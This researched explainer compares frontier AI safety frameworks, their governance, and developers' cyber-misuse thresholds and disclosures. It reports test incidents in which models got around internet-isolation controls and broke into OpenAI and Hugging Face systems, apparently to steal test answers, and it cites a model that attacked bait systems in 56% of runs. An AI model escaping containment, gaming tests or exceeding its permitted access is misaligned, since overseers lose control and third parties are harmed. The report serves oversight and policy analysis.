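# Frontier AI safety frameworks and what developers disclose about safeguards against cyber misuse

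## What is a frontier AI safety framework?

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. These companies, called frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The abilities could cause harm on a very large scale. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, help with cyber attacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

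Each company has its own name for this kind of document. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research by an international group of experts, mentions two general labels for such documents, "Frontier AI Frameworks" and "Safety and Security Frameworks".

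### The if-then rule

In most frameworks, companies promise that if a model reaches a stated ability, called a capability threshold, they will have stated safeguards in place before going further. A safeguard, which many companies call a "mitigation", is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or guarding the computers that hold it. This approach lets a company prepare for a dangerous ability without predicting when it will arrive. The company only has to describe the ability in advance, test for it regularly and have the safeguards ready.

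The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, and METR reprints the rule for each. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

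OpenAI applied the Critical rule to cyber attacks in August 2026. A model meets that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls. Axios reported the same day, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the framework required the company to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave OpenAI's conclusion that Astra did meet the threshold and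 that the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

So OpenAI acted more than three weeks before it reached a firm finding. It also said it would have government agencies and AI safety organisations test the model. But the company wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had crossed it and decided when the risk was small enough, using a standard ("sufficiently minimize") that leaves a great deal to judgement.

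### Where the frameworks came from

METR says it introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September of that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version that credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies (OpenAI, 2023). It set a blunter rule than the current version does. OpenAI would rate each model from low to critical in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below to be released, and high or below to be developed further. Google DeepMind's framework came out in 2024, and METR (2024) counts it as the third detailed policy to appear before governments took up the idea.

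At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had signed the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

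They also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except that a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. It should then share the details with trusted parties such as its home government. An outsider who finds little public information about a company's cyber safeguards therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the safeguards are weak or the company has used this exception.

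The UK government had added more names to the list by February 2025; METR counted four. The number of published frameworks more than doubled during 2025, and in December METR counted twelve: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these companies were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, were missing from METR's list ten months after the French summit. Not all twelve frameworks follow the if-then pattern closely, since METR found capability thresholds in only nine.

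Lawmakers have since drawn on these frameworks in writing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Some developers are now legally required to publish a framework.

Developers revise their frameworks often, so a claim about what a company commits to needs a version and a date. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy. The version of 8 July 2026 is the ninth, and five of the nine date from 2026. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite, so METR's comparison from December 2025 describes an Anthropic policy that no longer applies. OpenAI announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise its framework too.

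### Which document to read

A safety framework is one of several kinds of document in which a developer writes about risk, and people often confuse them. Anthropic publishes four kinds, so it is a useful example.

The framework sets out what the company promises to do in the future, though some of its contents are weaker than promises. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to commit to following on its own. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and states that these "are not hard commitments".

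A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model or a few models together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the safety tests that the company ran before release under its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with tests of how the models handle forbidden requests. Developers can update system cards after publication. For example, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on a new product to the Astra card almost four weeks after launch.

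A risk report is a periodic account that covers many models at once. Anthropic has promised to publish one every three to six months, covering every model it offers to the public and any internal model that poses markedly greater risks of certain kinds. The company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, and note where its practice has departed from the previous report. Anthropic acknowledges that risk reports and system cards share much of their content, but a system card doesn't have to include an overall verdict.

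The fourth kind is a compliance framework, which a developer writes to satisfy regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. One reason for having two documents is that SB 53 legally defines catastrophic risk, while Anthropic's policy uses the term more loosely. The capability thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyber attacks. The compliance framework does cover cyber offence, and rates what models can do in tiers.

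| What the reader wants to know | Where to look | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| What ability would oblige the developer to add safeguards or stop | Safety framework | Revised at irregular intervals, sometimes monthly |
| Whether a particular model has that ability, and how its safeguards did in tests | System card | With the model, sometimes amended later |
| How much risk remains across the developer's models, and what has changed | Risk report | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
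| How the developer handles the risks that a law defines | Compliance framework | When a law requires it |

News often arrives outside all four. OpenAI disclosed its finding about Astra in blog posts, and the system card came only with the release.

### How a cyber attack works

Most cyberattacks go through a series of stages, which the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the cyberattack chain. The attackers first study a target and the software it runs. They look for a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone make a program do things its makers never intended. They then write or buy an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access or control. Once inside, they try to keep their access long enough to achieve their goal, such as copying data or wrecking systems.

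Software makers fix the flaws they know about by releasing updates called patches, and an organisation that installs them promptly prevents many attacks. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists and prompt updating gives no protection. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends partly on zero-days because a model that could find many of them would threaten even careful organisations.

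Well-protected software has several barriers, and one flaw rarely gets an attacker past all of them, so attackers join exploits into chains. OpenAI describes a chain that Astra built against a hardened web browser. When the browser opened a certain file, the chain broke out of the sandbox, the sealed-off area where a browser runs code from the web, and ran commands on the computer itself. In a separate test, Astra combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

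AI models became good at some of these stages sooner than at others. Bengio and colleagues report that in a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. But in long attacks, models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from simple errors. As of February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack carried out by AI from start to finish. Within the next six months, models at two companies had broken into real systems they had not been told to attack.

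### Misuse and unauthorised model action

Cyber misuse is the deliberate use of a model to prepare or carry out a cyberattack. According to Bengio and colleagues, one AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in a break-in, with people stepping in only for the critical decisions.

In an unauthorised model action, a model does cyber harm that no user or developer asked for. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the cyber skills of several models under reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains the break-in as an attempt to cheat by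 stealing the answers to the test. OpenAI had asked the models for exploits as part of the test, but not for an attack on another company. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

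The two risks call for different protections. To guard against misuse, a developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs automated detectors on users' requests and the model's answers, and closes attackers' accounts. These measures help little when the user is one of the developer's own engineers running a legitimate test. In that case, the developer has to isolate the computers on which it trains and tests models, and monitor the model's own actions, long before any release.

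The tests for the two risks also differ. To check Astra for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the kind of evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident and included surrounding systems as bait, which the model had no permission to attack. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack them in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards. Astra never did. This is good evidence about the risk of unauthorised action but almost none about misuse, because a model that stays within its instructions may still follow instructions from a criminal.

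The documents can have the same gap. In an early risk report, Anthropic (2025) considered only harm from its models' own actions and left out cases in which people's deliberate harmful acts play a central part, so readers can't use the report to judge how well Anthropic guards against cyber misuse.

### Dual use

Cyber skills are dual use, meaning that the same ability serves attackers and defenders, which makes misuse harder to prevent. A security team has to find the flaws in its own software before someone else does, and it often writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Its request to a chatbot may be identical to an attacker's.

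Developers have to limit the help their models give attackers without blocking too much of the work of people who repair software. Bengio and colleagues add that restrictions may burden these defenders more than attackers. Attackers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use.

During a security emergency at Hugging Face, investigators needed to analyse the attack code, but the safety systems of commercial AI services blocked it, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. It is a strong argument for giving access to defenders who can prove an urgent need, but a weaker one for lifting the restrictions for everyone, because a developer could check who Hugging Face was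 but can't do the same for an anonymous account. OpenAI was cautious with Astra. It expected the launch safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intends, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

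## What do the published frameworks commit developers to do?

METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and identified nine common elements. The table shows what each element means in practice and which companies leave it out.

| Element | What the company undertakes | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Describe the abilities that would pose severe risk and call for stronger safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
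| Model weight security | Protect the trained model from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | Keep users from misusing the model's dangerous abilities | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold back a release if safeguards aren't ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards aren't ready | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
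| Full capability elicitation | Test in a way that brings out the most a model can do | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | Set when tests take place, such as before release | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | Have people inside or outside the company check that it follows the framework | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | Revise the framework from time to time, by a stated process | 12 | None |

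The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine elements, while Cohere's includes four. The elements that every company includes are the easiest to promise, since almost any developer can offer some safeguards, some oversight and a plan for revisions. Fewer companies promise to stop. If-then rules based on capability thresholds are no longer universal now that more companies have published frameworks. All the frameworks that METR studied in August 2024 used such thresholds, but three of the twelve do not.

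Weight security means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or the safeguards on the public product. For models at its High level, OpenAI requires strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent security audits.

Full capability elicitation is the rarest element, although thresholds mean little without it. A model that can write attack code but refuses to will look harmless in a test, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software available and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. It runs automated tests first, and experts can then investigate further. Companies can fall short of full elicitation unintentionally. Anthropic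 admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

Some companies test their models at fixed intervals, while others test when certain events occur. Anthropic at first promised a round of tests every three months. It finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release. It also tests internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and existing models when their conditions of use change significantly, for example when OpenAI lets customers train them further.

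METR counts whether a framework contains an element, not how strong that element is. For example, it counts Meta, Amazon and xAI as all having capability thresholds, though their commitments vary in strength. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. Amazon promises only "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses a threshold, and xAI lists thresholds that it "may utilize".

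### How binding the wording is

The frameworks mix firm promises, conditional promises and aims. A company has to keep a firm promise whatever happens. A conditional promise applies only after some event or judgement, and an aim commits the company only to try.

OpenAI's promise about releasing models at the High level is firmly worded ("We do not deploy"), but it covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A series of break-ins that cost companies a few billion dollars would fall outside it, although OpenAI says its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

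OpenAI also commits more firmly to the result than to how it will achieve it. It lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but says the list is not a definitive checklist. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published with the framework, advertised "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that it is still "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse. The commentary considers the stakes fairly low for models that stay on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw them and small cases of misuse will probably come to light before large ones. That is reasonable as long as the developer notices the misuse in time and nobody steals the model.

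Anthropic's firmest promises are about procedure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must publish its risk reports on schedule, show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees and commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. It also promises not to use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Outsiders can easily check some of these promises, such as whether a report came out on time, but only people with access to the model and its safeguards can judge whether a risk is small enough.

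Conditional commitments often depend on the company's own judgement. OpenAI will have outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It makes a stronger promise to publish, for major releases, the scope of its tests, the results in each risk area and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it will add information about the safeguards. OpenAI may shorten or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. The promise covers cyber safeguards but sets no minimum level of detail.

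Some statements that use "will" commit a developer only to an effort. Anthropic, for example, writes that it "will work toward a practice" of public outside review of its risk reports. A full review is required in two cases. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The second is when the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, asks for one.

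OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out both an expectation and a duty for models at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework" before any model reached that level, but the April 2025 version was still in force when Astra did. The rewrite was only under way in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by early December. This delay did not break a commitment, because OpenAI had never promised to update the framework in time. The framework does, however, require OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

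OpenAI's newer plans are also only aims so far. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and is still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

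Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, the one in METR's comparison, centers on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". This definition doesn't commit Google to a response, so the framework's strength depends on what Google promises to do once a model reaches a level. METR counts Google among the companies that set conditions for halting both release and development.

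### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the test results and safeguards for each release that the framework covers and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, and OpenAI states that the group can't "filibuster".

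OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety body, and the board of directors can overrule the leaders. A board committee can also review the leaders' decisions and demand reports. How well this works depends on the evidence that reaches the safety body and the board. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

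Under Anthropic's policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.4 has no rule for what happens if the CEO and the officer disagree. The board and the trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models are less dangerous given the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

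Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they change their frameworks. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each change and the leadership decides, as with releases. OpenAI's executives can therefore change the framework they have to follow, unless the board steps in.

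### OpenAI's competitor clause

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust the safeguards it requires in the relevant risk area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to back up that claim.

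Fortune (2025) described the change as covering a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and reported that safety experts were split on it. The argument for the clause is that once a dangerous ability is widely available, one company's safeguards can prevent less harm, as OpenAI points out, but still get in the way of legitimate users.

OpenAI's conditions do not allow it to match a careless competitor's safeguards without saying so. But the requirement to be more protective than the other developer is easy to meet if that developer has almost no safeguards. The main constraint is then the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

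Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough for a release, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. If a rival's release influences a decision in this way, OpenAI doesn't have to announce that it has adjusted its requirements. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards passed the normal test and didn't cite the competitor clause.

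### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what competitors did.

Version 3.0 replaced this unilateral promise with two lists, one of Anthropic's own plans and one of its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has kept both lists through version 3.4.

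The two lists differ most on AI that can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that even the most privileged insiders can't use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone up to the CEO. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still not meet its own recommendation.

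A duty to delay survives in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

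If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

These conditions leave out the situation that worries critics most, in which several companies are closely matched and some are careless. They also leave out cyber attacks. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so exceptional hacking skills alone wouldn't trigger a delay.

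None of the four updates that followed restored the old promise. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

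Version 3.4, from July, had mixed effects on openness. Anthropic must now disclose when it has redacted a public report, but it can share the fully unredacted report with as few as 200 employees instead of all regular staff. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December 2026.

### The debate over the rewrite

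Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, it said, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the original idea, partly to create a "forcing function", a commitment that makes a company work urgently on safeguards because it can't move ahead without them. Anthropic now wants its published safety goals to create similar pressure.

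There is some evidence that developers meet the goals they publish. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic reported success in October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the deadline wouldn't have blocked a release.

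The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle, so he pays less attention to its exact wording than he normally would. The timing strengthens his objection, because a promise to stop matters most when a developer has much to lose by stopping, and by its own account Anthropic withdrew this one before it faced the situation it feared.

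GovAI cautiously supports Anthropic's rewrite. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company won't follow, and it values the new goals and risk reports for their transparency, although both still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding comparable measures. GovAI thinks whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers respond.

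Much of this disagreement is about whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise. If it wouldn't have, the rewrite made the policy more honest and did little harm, but otherwise the public lost a real check on the company. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. That doesn't settle what Anthropic would have done, but it does show that a leading developer can slow down alone for a few weeks.

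Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive rather than a response to an incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the field needs to slow down but that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable.

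The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes act without a binding promise. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do if a pause lasted many months and competitors overtook it. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it.

In Amodei's proposals for new laws, what Anthropic recommends also differs from what it will do alone. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try out a 14-day waiting period.

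## At what point does a framework treat a model as a serious cyber threat?

A developer's if-then promises about cyber attacks take effect only when a model crosses a threshold, so which models get extra safeguards depends on the wording of the threshold. The table compares the thresholds of six developers. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon was accurate in January 2026 and comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six developers belong.

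| Developer and version | Level | What the model can do | Attacker's skill | Target's defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations |
| | Critical | Find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits with no human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated | "Hardened" |
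| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | None | No cyber threshold | | |
| Meta (January 2026) | Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network from start to finish, automatically | Not stated | Best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication |
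| | Cyber 2 | Automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Not stated | Popular software that follows best practice |
| | Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft (January 2026) | Medium | Partly automate single steps of minor attacks, such as phishing | Low | Not stated |
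| | High | Give meaningful uplift in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium | Includes critical infrastructure |
| | Critical | Give meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major flaws, or let experts carry out new strategies | Low, or expert with ample resources | "Hardened" for the expert's attacks |
| Amazon (January 2026) | One threshold | Give material uplift in finding new, valuable flaws, and automate their exploitation | Moderate | Not stated |

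Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do with other available tools. A hardened system is one whose owners have blocked the usual ways of breaking in. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity in addition to a password.

Of OpenAI's two levels, High covers models that make existing kinds of attack easier to automate and repeat, which could change the balance between attackers and defenders, and Critical covers models that create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI considers attacks that use new zero-days especially serious because they are rare and hard to predict. It fears that a single actor with a Critical model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. In February 2026, the company released the first model that it treated as High for cybersecurity, and it placed Astra at Critical about seven months later.

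### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google since January

The Forum lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". That wording comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is no longer in force. It was also weaker than a normal threshold. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy only that cyber operations "require significant investigation", without tying that concern to particular safeguards.

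Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets no cyber threshold and doesn't describe cyber operations as a concern. Anthropic's risk reports must cover at least the dangers the policy lists, so the company could leave cyber misuse out of a report without breaking its own rules. Anthropic grades cyber ability only in its compliance framework.

OpenAI also defines three cyber tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal compliance document from May 2026. Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold, and Tier 2 closely follows the High one. Tier 1, the lowest, can include a model that gives material technical help to attacks already under way, if the attackers use known methods.

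OpenAI's compliance document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although the legal threshold for harm is much lower, OpenAI describes dangerous abilities in almost the same way in both documents.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still has a section on cyber misuse. In a note added to its announcement of version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) says the April 2026 update introduces "tracked capability levels" in certain areas. The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its main levels. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.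 The objection is especially strong for cyber attacks if Google still uses the wording from version 3.0, because a test score doesn't measure "expected harm". Google would have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

### Two shared ideas

The Frontier Model Forum sees the industry coming to agree on two dangers: a model that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out an entire attack without human help.

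Models that help people carry out attacks and models that act autonomously would both make serious attacks more common. Few people have the skills for a sophisticated attack, and a model that supplies the missing knowledge would add to their number. A fully autonomous model could run day and night against many targets, while human attackers need sleep and can only work on a few at once.

The developers' thresholds differ more than the Forum's summary suggests. Only Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill level. Amazon gives the example of someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyber attacks, and Microsoft has separate wording for beginners and experts. OpenAI and Meta focus on automation and don't mention who is using the model. Google specifies neither a skill level nor a degree of automation.

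Most developers pay little attention to what their models could do for highly skilled attackers, such as government hacking teams. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, because it covers experts who use a model to attack hardened targets. The Forum notes that highly skilled attackers may gain less from a model but could do the most harm. It doesn't settle how to count many small gains. A model that makes thousands of beginners slightly better might upset the balance between attackers and defenders without making any one of them capable of a catastrophe.

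Frameworks come closest to agreeing on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws. The Forum reports that nearly every company treats discovering them as a major step up from exploiting known flaws.

Meta defines its levels by outcomes, such as a break-in at a well-protected company, while the other five entries in the Forum's list describe abilities. Outcomes are closer to the harm that people care about, but they are harder to test than abilities, because the developer needs a realistic scenario and has to judge how much the model contributed. A developer that measures abilities still has to work out how much real damage they could lead to. Meta's Cyber 2 also depends on how quickly defenders patch flaws. If they used AI to patch faster, the same model could drop back below the threshold. That makes some sense, since the danger would be smaller, but Meta would have to know how fast the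 rest of the world was patching.

### How the vague words work in practice

A hypothetical model can find unknown flaws in the accounting programs used by thousands of mid-sized companies and write working exploits for them. With its help, someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking can break into one of these companies in a week. But the user has to choose the target and steer the model through each stage of the attack. The model fails against up-to-date web browsers and companies that install every patch and require multi-factor authentication.

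This model would almost certainly meet Amazon's threshold, because the user matches Amazon's example and the model automates the exploits. Microsoft would probably rate it High. It would not meet Meta's Cyber 1 threshold, because it can't complete an attack alone or get into a well-protected network. It probably wouldn't meet Cyber 2 either, unless the accounting programs counted as popular software that follows best security practice.

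OpenAI would have a harder decision, because its Safety Advisory Group could defend rating the model either High or below High. The model automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter to thousands of companies, which suggests High. But the threshold is about removing the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, and needing a user to steer every attack is still a bottleneck. The model would clearly fall short of Critical. Google's decision would depend on a forecast of damage, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

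Suppose the model improves and can break into a company that installs patches within a month but doesn't require multi-factor authentication. Meta's example of good protection includes both measures, so the model would still fall outside Cyber 1. It is unclear whether the company would be "reasonably hardened" in OpenAI's sense. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that experts disagree on what counts as best practice in security and suggests that the industry may need to settle the question.

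"Significant", "meaningful" and "material" are also hard to apply, because none of the thresholds gives a number. If a user would need six months for a break-in without the model and four months with it, it is unclear whether that counts as a material uplift. The Forum admits that developers have to use their own judgement, and that this makes it harder to compare safety standards across companies.

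Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what the developer compares it with. Amazon counts only uplift beyond "other publicly available research or tools". If a free open-weight model already saved the attacker the same two months, Amazon could conclude that its model added nothing. Its threshold may become harder to cross as dangerous tools spread. When OpenAI chose which risks to track, it used a fixed baseline of what people could do with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI, but it did not include a baseline in its cyber thresholds.

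### How developers test for cyber ability

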